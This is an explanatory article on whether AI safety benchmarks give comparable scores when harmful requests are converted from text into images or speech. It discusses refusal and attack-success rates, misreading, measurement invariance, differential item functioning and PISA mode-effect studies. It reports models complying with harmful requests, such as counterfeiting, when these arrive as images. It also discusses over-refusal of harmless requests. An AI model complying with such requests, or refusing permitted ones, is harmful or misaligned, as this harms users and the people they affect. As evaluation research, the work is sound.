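# Do safety benchmarks measure the same thing in text, images and speech?

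## What changes when a safety test moves from text to images or speech

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers and outside researchers test how safely these models reply using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Many safety benchmarks began as typed text. Models now also accept photographs, video and speech, so researchers convert written requests into those forms to reuse them. The form in which a request reaches a model (text, image, video, audio or a combination) is its modality. Models often score differently on the converted requests, sometimes because they behave less safely when they see or hear a request and sometimes because of the test itself.

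### One request in four forms

Someone who wants to print copies of a banknote that shops will accept can ask how to do it in several ways. They can type the question, send an image of the written question, ask it aloud, or send a photograph of a banknote with the typed words "How do I print copies of this that shops will accept?" In a benchmark, the image of the question, the photograph with its typed words and the recording would each be a parallel version of the typed item, which is a conversion into another modality that is meant to leave the request unchanged.

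Benchmarks use all of these conversions. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts whose harmful meaning appears only when a model combines a photograph with a short text, and each prompt has a text-only equivalent that names the object. To test GPT-4o, a model that converses by voice, OpenAI turned existing written tests into audio with text-to-speech software, according to its safety documentation (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024).

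Whether the request is text, an image or speech, a grader decides whether the reply counts as safe. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Researchers then report percentages such as the refusal rate (the share of requests that the model declines) and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer). The two need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, a model might mistake the banknote for a train ticket and explain how to print tickets at home. Such replies are more common with pictures. Röttger and colleagues tested MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from 2024, and classed 9.0% of its replies to the photograph prompts as "safe by accident", meaning harmless only because the model did not recognise the risk. The figure was 2.3% for the typed equivalents.

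Neither percentage measures over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks or sounds harmful. A model over-refuses if, for example, it is sent the same photograph and declines to say whose portrait is on the note because banknotes look suspicious. A converted benchmark needs harmless items to detect this, since a model that declined every photograph would have a perfect refusal rate. Labelling these cases takes care. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal in models that take images, points out that a model that reads harmful words out of a picture copies them into text and so spreads them. Refusing to do so may be a legitimate design choice, even where the question looks innocent.

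### Where a difference in scores can arise

Moving a safety test from text to images or speech can change the score by changing what information the model extracts from the input, what the request means, how the model responds, or how the grader labels the answer.

The most obvious change is that the model has to recognise what is in the image or recording. It may misread small letters, mishear a word or mistake one object for another, and these errors can lead to unsafe replies. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated image recognition separately from safety for five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash. In 38 cases a model clearly failed to recognise the picture. Twenty-five of those replies were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe, and 4 were both safe and useful. In one of the useful replies, the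 model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a fictional 100,000-yen note but still warned that counterfeiting is a crime. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out counting every misread picture as a safe outcome.

The meaning of a prompt can change even when the model recognizes the picture correctly. One typed prompt in the same study asked about jumping in front of a train, and the image version replaced "a train" with "this" beside a photograph of one. Three open models gave sensible warnings to the typed question. When shown the image version, one objected that it was a still picture, not a real place, and another advised boarding from the platform. These models were no longer answering the typed question. A human reader would probably have understood "this", so one could call the result a failure of comprehension rather than a flaw in the test item.

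Moving a test to speech can add meaning as well as lose it. For example, a question about how many tablets to take needs a different answer if the speaker sounds like a small child. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of matched text and audio tests, found that models refused explicitly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Failures were much larger when the risk came from the speaker or the surroundings, and models often answered as usual. Because a transcript of the words alone would not be an equivalent test in these cases, the benchmark includes text versions that also describe the audible cue.

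Most people who say that a model is less safe with images are talking about how it decides whether to refuse. The clearest evidence about that decision comes from tests that keep the harmful text and change only the picture, because the model can then read the request in every condition. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports such a comparison for ten models that accept images. Five of them refused more than 90% of the harmful requests whatever picture came with the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, refused 90.7% of the requests as text alone and 76.9% with a harmful image added. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with a picture, rising from 85.6% without one to between 88% and 99% with one, even a blank one. A blank picture adds nothing to the request, so that rise, if it is more than chance, must come from how the model decides.

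The same answer can be graded differently depending on the format. OpenAI normally scored only the words of a spoken reply, so tone of voice did not count. When Noe and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automatic grader, it caught 34% of the answers that people had judged unsafe when it was given the picture, and 24% when it was not. Human raters can also follow different rules. *MSTS* counts every refusal as safe, whereas the Japanese raters marked some refusals as mild violations because the refusals did nothing to stop a user who was about to do something dangerous.

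A behavioural gap is a real difference in how a model acts on the same request in two modalities when it has understood the request in both. The gap arises when the model decides how to respond. A difference caused by the test items, their conversion between modalities or the grading is a measurement artifact. Misreading an image or mishearing speech is harder to classify, because the error comes from the model rather than the test but reveals little about the model's willingness to help with a harmful request, such as forgery.

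### The same results under different measures

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests as text, refuses 90 and complies with 10. A researcher then converts all 100 into images. The model now refuses 50, complies with 20, and misreads the other 30 and gives irrelevant answers.

| Measure | Text | Images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
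| Refusal rate among understood requests | 90% | 71.4% | −18.6 points |
| Attack success rate among understood requests | 10% | 28.6% | +18.6 points |

The refusal rate falls by 40 points, but 30 of those points come from misread pictures and only ten from additional compliance. The attack success rate rises by ten points, which sounds worse when reported as a doubling. Dividing the 20 harmful answers by the 70 requests that the model understood gives 28.6%. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of this kind, using a harmless question about each input to check that the model understood it.

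The rate among understood requests is the closest estimate of the behavioural gap, but it is not exact because the 30 misread requests may differ from the other 70, perhaps because they are longer or more technical. If the model had read those 30 correctly, attack success in images would have been between 20% (if it refused them all) and 50% (if it complied with them all). The behavioural gap could therefore be anywhere between 10 and 40 points.

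The example also assumes that all 30 irrelevant answers are harmless. If they were unsafe as often as the recognition failures in the Japanese study (9 in 38), about 7 would be unsafe, and a grader that counts any unsafe reply, relevant or not, would report an attack success rate of 27% instead of 20%.

### Two constructs that a user may want

Which figure matters depends on the construct, meaning the attribute a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. People who compare safety scores across formats tend to have one of two constructs in mind but do not always say which.

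One thing a safety benchmark can measure is a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, whatever format they arrive in. Researchers need to measure this tendency when they ask whether safety training on text carries over to speech. So does a developer who wants to use good results on a written benchmark as evidence about a new voice product. For these users, a harmless response that results from misreading a picture is closer to a missing observation than to a safe answer.

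The other construct is safe behaviour in a given format. A company about to release an assistant that answers questions about photographs needs to know how often customers will get harmful answers, so the test should include cases where the assistant misreads the photograph. In the example, the right figure for the company is 20 harmful answers in 100, and the 30 useless answers are a separate quality problem. It matters more here that the test inputs resemble real ones. OpenAI warned that synthetic speech may not represent how users talk, and that an apparent mistake by the model may be a fault in the conversion to audio.

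A good result for one format can also stop holding as the model improves. Röttger and colleagues note that a model that is safe only because it misunderstands requests might well give unsafe answers if it were more capable. In the example, suppose an update taught the model to read every picture and changed nothing else. If it complied with the newly readable requests as often as with the rest, attack success would rise from 20% to about 29%, even though its disposition had stayed the same.

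*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) helps with this choice by distinguishing a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct in a narrower sense, an abstract quality that an evaluator can only infer. The rate of harmful answers to customers' photographs is a criterion. To support a claim about it, an evaluator mainly has to show that the test covers the relevant requests (content validity) and that the result holds outside the test conditions (external validity). A disposition across formats is a construct, so a claim about it needs more evidence. Scores should agree with other measures of the same tendency (convergent validity) and should not simply reflect something else, such as skill at reading pictures (discriminant validity). Under this framework, validity depends on the claim drawn from a score, so the 20% in the example could be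 good evidence about a photo assistant but poor evidence about a general willingness to help forgers.

### How much evidence of validity benchmarks offer

Benchmark papers are often vague about what they measure, even before anyone converts the test to images or speech. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested; the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that require audio or video, so these figures don't cover speech.

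In a second review, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 38% explicitly grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. The reviewers describe the usual score as a proxy of a proxy, because a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number computed from the replies stands in for behaviour on those prompts. Converting a benchmark to images or speech adds another proxy, since the picture or recording stands in for the original prompt.

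A stricter definition of validity, from psychology, shows why that extra link matters. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this as a dissent from the more common view, which they share, that validity is a property of interpretations and claims. Both views can be used here, because a claim about a disposition across formats is a claim about a cause.

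If two models are equally unwilling to help a forger but one reads pictures better, their refusal rates on the image version of a test will differ because of that reading ability, not because of their willingness to help. Statisticians use the term "measurement invariance" for the requirement that a score relate to the trait it is meant to measure in the same way in the text and image versions.

It is uncertain whether a model has one safety tendency that governs its responses to typed, pictured and spoken requests, or separate habits for each. When a neutral question accompanied the image, the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* refused 61% to 100% of harmful texts shown as pictures of words and 10% to 93% of harmful photographs. The difference could reflect separate habits, or only that the photographs convey the harm less clearly.

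Even within text, a safety benchmark may measure more than one tendency. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied Borsboom's condition to the answers of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found that a single underlying trait did not account for the pattern of passes and failures. Treating direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as separate traits fitted the data better. A conversion to images or speech that made only the long scenarios hard to read would lower a model's overall refusal rate without changing how it handles direct requests.

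## The statistical theory of comparable scores

A refusal rate depends on both the AI model being tested and the requests in the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models built for school and psychological tests, separates these two effects. The models calculate the chance that a test-taker passes an item from a quality of the test-taker and a few properties of the item. In a safety test, the test-taker is an AI model, each item is a harmful request, and a refusal counts as a pass.

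### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter logistic model, each AI model i has a latent trait θᵢ, a single number that here represents its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers cannot observe θᵢ directly, so they estimate it from which requests the AI model refuses.

Each item j has two numbers. Its difficulty, bⱼ, is the value of θ at which a model is as likely to refuse as to comply. A request that sounds innocent has a high difficulty, because only very cautious models refuse it. Its discrimination, aⱼ, describes how sharply the item separates models below that point from models above it. The chance of a refusal follows from

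logit P(refusal) = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where the logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 is a probability of 50%, a logit of 1 is 73% and a logit of 2 is 88%. Negative logits mirror these, so −1 is 27%.

A model with θ = 0 refuses a request with b = 0 half the time, whatever the discrimination. A model with θ = 1 refuses it 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. The scale of θ is arbitrary, so researchers usually set it by giving one group, such as the models tested on text, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

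The statistical model assumes that θ accounts for everything an AI model's answers to different items have in common. A benchmark would break that assumption if it included ten rewordings of one request or measured several tendencies at once. Stewart and colleagues found that one trait did not fit HarmBench, and used an extended form in which each AI model has several values of θ and each item has a discrimination for each of them.

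### Levels of measurement invariance

*Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) defines a test as invariant if test-takers with the same level of the latent trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. When the groups are formats, a model tested on typed requests and an equally cautious model tested on photographs must have the same chance of each score. Average scores can still differ between formats. If models really are less cautious with photographs, an invariant test will give them lower scores there.

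Researchers usually check for invariance in steps. The steps are easiest to follow for a graded item, for example one on which a grader rates the safety of each reply from 1 to 5:

rating = intercept + loading × θ + error

The loading corresponds to discrimination in the two-parameter model, and the intercept to difficulty. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) sets out four levels of invariance and the comparisons that each permits.

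| Level | What must be the same in both formats | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average level of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | The same as for scalar |

Configural invariance requires only that items group into the same factors in each format. It would fail if typed items grouped into direct requests and long scenarios, while photographs of the same items grouped by legibility.

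Metric invariance puts both formats in the same units. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.5 in text and in images, but an intercept of 4.0 in text and 3.6 in images. Two models one unit of θ apart differ by half a rating point in either format, so a researcher can compare the order and spacing of models, or test whether caution rises equally fast with model size in both. But a model that is equally cautious in both formats still has an average rating 0.4 lower in images. Claims such as "models are less safe with images" compare averages, so they need scalar invariance.

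In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests. Three underlying abilities explained most of the pattern in their scores, but the model fit poorly unless it let men and women with the same abilities have different average scores on a few tests. One of these was a test of general information, where Meredith attributed the difference to the men in the sample having had more education.

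Specialists disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip it, because averages and relations are comparable without it. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing a construct across groups, and Meredith argues that fair selection requires it. The case for it is strongest when a decision depends on the score. For example, a developer might release only models that score at least 95%. If a model's long-run score is 93% in both text and images, but its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points in text and four in images, it has about a 16% chance of reaching 95% in text and a 31% chance in images.

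The strict level is harder to ignore for pass-or-fail items. Meredith treats such an item as an underlying continuous response that counts as a pass once it crosses a threshold, and asserts that the response curve is the same in every group only if that underlying response is strictly invariant. Extra noise flattens the curve, so a conversion to images that only adds noise would lower an item's discrimination, even if the average underlying response stayed the same.

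A researcher tests for the levels by fitting a loose model, adding one set of equality constraints at a time, and checking whether the fit gets noticeably worse. Full invariance is rare in survey data, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, so many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two items have equal loadings and intercepts. Some studies have found this inadequate, while more recent simulations found it sufficient under various conditions. Two items that meet this standard are not much basis for comparing scores on a benchmark of several hundred items, and the researcher still has to identify those two.

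### Differential item functioning

Invariance can fail because of a single item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when the chance of passing it differs between groups or formats after matching on the latent trait. *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to measuring early development, gives climbing stairs as an example. One child may pass this item and an equally able child may fail it because only the first grew up around stairs.

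Matching distinguishes DIF from a plain difference in results. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) call the plain difference "impact" and stress that a fair comparison needs comparable test-takers. If the models that accept speech are newer and more cautious than the models that accept only text, they will refuse more requests even if no item shows DIF.

DIF is uniform when an item's difficulty changes and its discrimination stays the same. Converting the item then shifts every model's probability of refusal in the same direction. DIF is non-uniform when the discrimination changes. For example, suppose a request has b = 0 in both formats, but its discrimination falls from 2 in text to 0.5 as a blurred photograph. A cautious model with θ = 1 would go from refusing 88% of the time to 62%, and a compliant model with θ = −1 would go from 12% to 38%. In a pool with equal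 numbers of each, the average refusal rate would be 50% in both formats, so comparing averages would miss the change.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The most widely used test for DIF, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, needs only counts. Statisticians devised it to combine several two-by-two tables into one result. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discussed its use on test items at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation.

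Suppose a researcher gives 80 models the same set of typed requests and uses the results to divide the models into a low band and a high band of 40 each. Within each band, 20 randomly chosen models then receive one further request as text, and the other 20 receive the same request as an image.

| Band | Version | Refuse | Comply | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Text | 8 | 12 | 40% |
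| Low | Image | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| High | Text | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| High | Image | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The first step is to work out an odds ratio in each band. In the low band the odds of refusing are 8 to 12 for text and 4 to 16 for images, so the odds ratio is (8 × 16) / (12 × 4) = 2.67. In the high band it is (18 × 5) / (2 × 15) = 3.00. The two ratios are close, which suggests uniform DIF.

The next step is to combine the bands. For each one, the researcher multiplies text refusals by image compliances and divides by the number of models in the band, then adds up the results. The same sum for text compliances and image refusals goes underneath:

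common odds ratio = (8 × 16 / 40 + 18 × 5 / 40) / (12 × 4 / 40 + 2 × 15 / 40) = 5.45 / 1.95 ≈ 2.79

Among comparable models, the odds of refusal are thus about 2.8 times as high for the typed version. The ratio of the probabilities of refusal is smaller, as the percentages in the table show.

ETS converts the ratio to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which here gives about −2.42. The minus sign means the image version is harder to refuse. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual cut-offs, under which an absolute value below 1 is negligible and one of 1.5 or more is large, so by size this is a large effect.

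A flag for large DIF also requires the value to be significantly greater than 1, and 80 models are too few to show that. The standard error is about 1.33 on the delta scale, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.0 to +0.2. Because that interval includes zero, the ETS rules would classify the item as having negligible DIF. If the percentages stayed the same, it would take about 190 models to classify the DIF as large on a one-sided test at the 5% level. Maeda and Lu note that DIF analysis ordinarily needs hundreds or thousands of test-takers in each group. School systems have that many, but safety researchers are usually limited to the few dozen models that accept the format in question, and many of those are variants of one another.

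Testing a benchmark's many items can also produce false flags. If none of 400 converted requests had DIF, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 20 of them. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, warns that a sizeable share of flags may be false when only about 5% of items are flagged. Raising the threshold would remove some false flags, but also some real ones.

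### The logistic-regression test

The Mantel-Haenszel test is weak against non-uniform DIF, because opposite effects in different bands cancel out. It also treats all models in a band as equal. Logistic regression avoids both problems by using the estimated trait itself and letting the effect of format vary with it:

logit P(refusal) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂m + β₃θm

Here m is 0 for text and 1 for images. The researcher fits the equation three times, first with θ alone, then with the format term β₂ added, and then with the interaction β₃ added. If the format term improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the item has uniform DIF. If the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

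The 80-model example gives only bands, so a band indicator stands in for θ. Without the interaction, the image version lowers the logit of refusal by about 1.03, which is the same odds ratio of about 2.8. With the interaction, the drop is 0.98 in the low band and 1.10 in the high band. These drops differ by 0.12, with a standard error of about 1.16. The data therefore show no sign of non-uniform DIF, but with a standard error this large they could reveal only a very large amount of it.

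### When the same models take both versions

Safety researchers rarely need to split their models at random. A person may remember a question they have already answered, but a model that starts a fresh conversation does not, so each model can receive both versions. The two answers are then paired, not independent, and a statistical test that treats them as coming from separate models will get the uncertainty wrong.

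The significance of a difference in paired data depends on how many models switch in each direction. Suppose the figures in the table came from 40 models, 20 in each band, that each answered both versions. Together they refused the typed request 26 times and the image 19 times. If every model that refused the image also refused the text, then seven models switched from refusing to complying and none switched the other way. McNemar's test, which tests whether switches in the two directions are equally common, gives a p-value of 0.016. But the same totals could come from 13 switches towards compliance and six towards refusal, and the p-value would then be 0.17. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if researchers publish only the two refusal rates.

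Pairing also improves the matching because each model is compared with itself. This amounts to a Mantel-Haenszel test with one band per model, and the odds ratio is the number of switches in one direction divided by the number in the other. In a regression, a random term for each model serves a similar purpose. But a model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so some switches would happen even if the researcher sent the typed version twice.

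### Why the data cannot settle which side changed

A paired design holds the model constant, but its tendency to refuse may still depend on the format. To allow for this, the two-parameter model needs two more terms:

logit P(refusal) = aⱼ(θᵢ + ηᵢₘ − bⱼ − δⱼₘ)

The term ηᵢₘ is the real change in model i when requests arrive in modality m, and δⱼₘ is the change in the difficulty of item j when someone converts it to that modality. Both are zero for text.

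Now add the same constant to every η and every δ. The constant enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and every predicted probability stays as it was. Suppose a = 1 for all items and a typical model refuses a typical typed request 73% of the time, a logit of 1. As images, the requests get a refusal rate of 50%, a logit of 0. All of these accounts predict exactly that result:

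| Account | η for every model | δ for every item | Refusal rate in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models became less cautious | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half of each | −0.5 | +0.5 | 50% |
| Items became harder to refuse | 0 | +1 | 50% |
| Models became more cautious, items much harder | +0.5 | +1.5 | 50% |

More models or more items would not help, because the accounts make the same predictions about every possible answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for two groups of people in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, where a constant can be shifted between the groups' average difference and the item effects without changing the model's predictions. They note that for tests of at least three items and very large groups, this shift is the only thing in their model that the data cannot determine.

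Relative changes can still be measured. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that only the relative difficulty of items can be determined from responses, and they therefore define DIF for pairs of items. By the same logic, a researcher who converts a benchmark can find out which requests and which models changed most. If one model's logits fall by 2 on average and another's by 0.5 on the same items, the first model changed by 1.5 more, but the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the second model changed at all.

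Exam boards get round this with an assumption that safety researchers cannot make. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) moved its PISA tests of 15-year-olds from paper to computer, it randomly assigned students to one or the other. The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*, which compares three statistical models of mode effects, explains that random assignment justified assuming equal ability in both groups. Random assignment makes θ equal on average but does not determine η, so this assumption in effect sets the average η to zero and attributes any shift to the items. That is sensible if using a keyboard does not change how much science students know. But safety researchers are trying to find out whether a picture changes a model's willingness to refuse.

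The problem also affects the 80-model example. Because the bands came from a common typed test, the effect of −2.42 combines any real change in the models with any change in the item. If the researcher had instead banded each model by its score on its own version of a whole benchmark, a conversion that made every request equally hard to read would have lowered all the image scores together. Each image model would then have been grouped with a less cautious text model that had a similar total, and almost no item would have shown DIF, even though the conversion had damaged every one.

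Even a perfect estimate of η would not exactly equal the behavioural gap. If a model reads pictures worse than the other models do, its η would include its extra misreadings. Separating misreading from reduced caution requires a comprehension probe, like the harmless question about each input in *Omni-SafetyBench*.

### Anchor items and outside evidence

One way to determine the missing constant is to assume that some items, called anchor items, work the same way in both formats. Setting δ to zero for a single anchor item is enough to determine the average η, and therefore every other δ.

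The conclusion can depend on the choice of anchor. Suppose that conversion lowers the logit of refusal by 1.0 for nine items and by 0.2 for a tenth, all with a = 1. If the tenth item is the anchor, we conclude that the models became slightly less cautious (η = −0.2) and the other nine items became much harder to refuse (δ = 0.8). If the anchor is one of the nine, we conclude that the models became much less cautious (η = −1.0) and the tenth item became easier to refuse (δ = −0.8). A model that refused 73% of typed requests would refuse 69% of faithfully converted ones under the first anchor, but only 50% under the second.

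Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, describes the search for anchors as circular. Finding items that did not change requires comparing items across groups on a common scale, but building that scale requires items that did not change. A traditional workaround, purification, starts with a provisional set of anchors, tests each item against it, drops those that show DIF and repeats. Halpin notes that purification can produce too many false flags once about a quarter of the items have DIF in the same direction.

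Newer methods don't need named anchors, but they assume that most items are free of DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute item effects. In the ten-item example, that sum is 0.8 if we attribute a change of −1.0 to the models and 7.2 if we attribute −0.2, so the method gives −1.0. When all items discriminate equally, it gives the right constant if more than half of them are free of DIF. Halpin's method treats items with DIF as outliers, and its guarantee also requires fewer than half the items to have DIF.

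The assumption that most items are unaffected is difficult to defend when a whole benchmark has been converted. Because the same software rendered every picture in the same typeface, or the same synthetic voice read every request, a flaw in the conversion is likely to affect most items. If the nine items above were screenshots in tiny type and only the tenth was legible, a majority-based method would classify the nine as clean and the tenth as faulty, and would attribute the effect of the tiny type to the models. Halpin makes a similar point about tests translated or adapted for a new population, where researchers cannot assume that only a few items have changed or reliably identify the unchanged ones in advance.

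Candidate anchors for a safety test have to come from its design. One option is to leave some requests as typed text and attach a blank picture, as *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* did. Their wording is unchanged, so a δ of zero is plausible. But using these items as anchors for photographs assumes that a blank picture changes a model's caution as much as a photograph that carries the request, and it may well change it less. Another option is to use only converted items whose content every model can state correctly and whose meaning human judges rate as unchanged. These checks give better evidence than a statistical majority, though they could leave an unrepresentative set of short, simple requests.

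Outside evidence can help even when it doesn't identify a perfect anchor. With equal discriminations, the average observed change in logits equals the average η minus the average δ. If the observed change is −1.0, and a separate study of legibility and meaning shows that conversion made the items 0 to 0.3 logits harder to refuse on average, then the models' own change lies between −1.0 and −0.7. A model that refused 73% of the typed requests would refuse between 50% and 57% of faithful image versions, a range narrow enough to support the claim that it became less cautious.

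### Why DIF is not always bias

Even with a secure anchor, a flagged item may not be faulty. According to ETS, DIF makes a question unfair only if the difference comes from something the question is not meant to measure. ETS gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but may be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

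Maeda and Lu looked for the sources of DIF in 42,180 English and mathematics items written for state tests in American schools. They trained language models to predict each item's DIF from its wording, for eight pairs of groups, and used an attribution method to find the words that most influenced the predictions. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair. Some of the influential words looked like noise ("a", "two", "for"), and names such as John and Karen tended to favour White students. But many were terms from English or mathematics, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation".

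Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF reflected parts of the syllabus that the tests deliberately included. Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing items, perhaps because girls write better than boys with the same overall score. Boys with that score must then do better on the other items, but their advantage is spread over many more items, so only the writing items stand out. This evidence is suggestive, since it rests on correlations and their own reading of word lists. The item writers had also followed guidelines meant to prevent bias, so the tests probably contained less of it than a hastily converted benchmark would.

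Meredith derived the same mechanism mathematically. If a test measures one dominant trait and some minor ones, and groups differ on a minor one, a statistical model with a single trait will show apparent item bias. This could easily happen with a safety benchmark. For example, a benchmark might contain 90 direct requests and ten long scenarios, and the AI models tested might read every picture correctly but really be less cautious when a scenario arrives as an image. Once text and image results were matched on total score, the ten scenarios would show DIF. An evaluator who deleted them as faulty would remove the only items that measured the difference in behaviour.

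## Experiments on people who took the same test on paper and on computer

Education researchers have compared paper and computer versions of the same tests for about 40 years. They call a change in results caused by how a test is delivered a "mode effect." The best of these experiments randomly assign students to paper or computer, so differences in ability cannot explain a gap between the groups. These experiments are the closest precedent for converting a safety benchmark from text to images or speech, but the change is smaller because students read the questions in both versions.

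### The PISA 2015 field trial

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every three years. Most countries switched from paper to computers in 2015, and the OECD wanted to keep comparing new scores with old ones. In a 2014 trial, software assigned the students in each participating school to one of three groups. About 23% answered questions from earlier PISA rounds on paper, 33% answered the same questions on computer, and 43% answered new questions on computer. The evidence on mode effects comes from the first two groups, for which the OECD assembled 18 paper booklets and made an equivalent computer form of each.

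The random assignment seems to have worked. Among 57 national or language samples, the paper and computer groups differed significantly in gender in only one sample, and in school grade in only one. Their reported internet use differed in 20. The OECD suspects that the test mode affected how students answered the questionnaire, rather than that the groups really differed, because the computer groups filled it in after two hours of work on a screen.

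The analysts then estimated the difficulty of each question separately for paper and computer. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.94 overall and at 0.92 to 0.95 within each subject. The OECD took these high correlations to imply that the paper and computer versions measure the same constructs.

A high correlation between question difficulties on paper and on computer means that the same questions are hard in both modes, but every question could still be harder in one mode. Suppose five questions have difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 logits on paper, and each is 0.3 logits harder on computer. The correlation is exactly 1, but if the questions have a discrimination of 1, a student with a 50% chance of answering the middle question correctly on paper has only a 43% chance on computer. With a correlation of 0.94, individual questions can also change in difficulty by different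 amounts. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit in each mode, predicting the computer difficulty from the paper one gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.34 logits.

### Three models of the mode effect

To find out what kind of mode effect it had, the OECD fitted three rival models to the answers. In the notation of the two-parameter model, the logit of a correct answer on computer is one of these:

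- one shift for all items: aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) − δ
- a shift for each item: aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) − δⱼ
- a second ability: aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + cⱼτᵢ

Under the one-shift model, the computer makes every question harder by the same amount, which could happen if reading from a screen were more tiring. Under the item-specific model, some questions can become harder while others become easier or stay the same. Under the last model, each student has a second ability τᵢ, such as skill with computers, and cⱼ is how much question j depends on it.

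The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares such models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for every extra parameter. Lower values are better. The table shows how far the AIC fell as the models became more flexible.

| Subject | Fall from one shift to a shift for each item | Further fall with a second ability |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 16,739 | 4,750 |
| Mathematics | 7,039 | 713 |
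| Reading | 10,176 | 2,115 |
| Financial literacy | 2,097 | 155 |

The model with a second ability fit best in every subject, but the OECD chose the item-specific model because it was simpler and gave students almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.999. By the usual rule of thumb, an AIC difference of more than about ten is strong evidence, but in a sample of about 150,000 students even trivial effects produce a difference that large. The choice was reasonable for reporting school results. A safety researcher would have more reason to hesitate, because the simpler model does not allow test-takers to react differently to the same change of format.

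The item-specific model still needs anchor items to link the two modes, and the analysts used the questions that showed no significant mode effect. The OECD therefore claimed strong (scalar) invariance for only a subset of the questions, and weak (metric) invariance for all the older ones. In the German data, the subset was 56 of 77 linking questions in science, 36 of 66 in mathematics and 47 of 82 in reading (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020, *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*). But a question with no significant mode effect may still have a small one, and small effects in the same direction add up over a whole test.

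After these adjustments, the OECD compared the paper and computer groups within each of 57 national samples. The average difference was at most 0.03 logits in any subject, and only six of the 171 comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the averages understate any shift common to all countries, because the item terms had already absorbed much of it. Results also varied widely between samples. In mathematics, they ranged from 0.36 logits lower on computer to 0.28 higher. The OECD warned that the national samples were too small to reveal small or moderate effects, and that several hundred of the roughly 2,760 schools had used only one mode.

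### Lower scores in Germany, Ireland and Sweden

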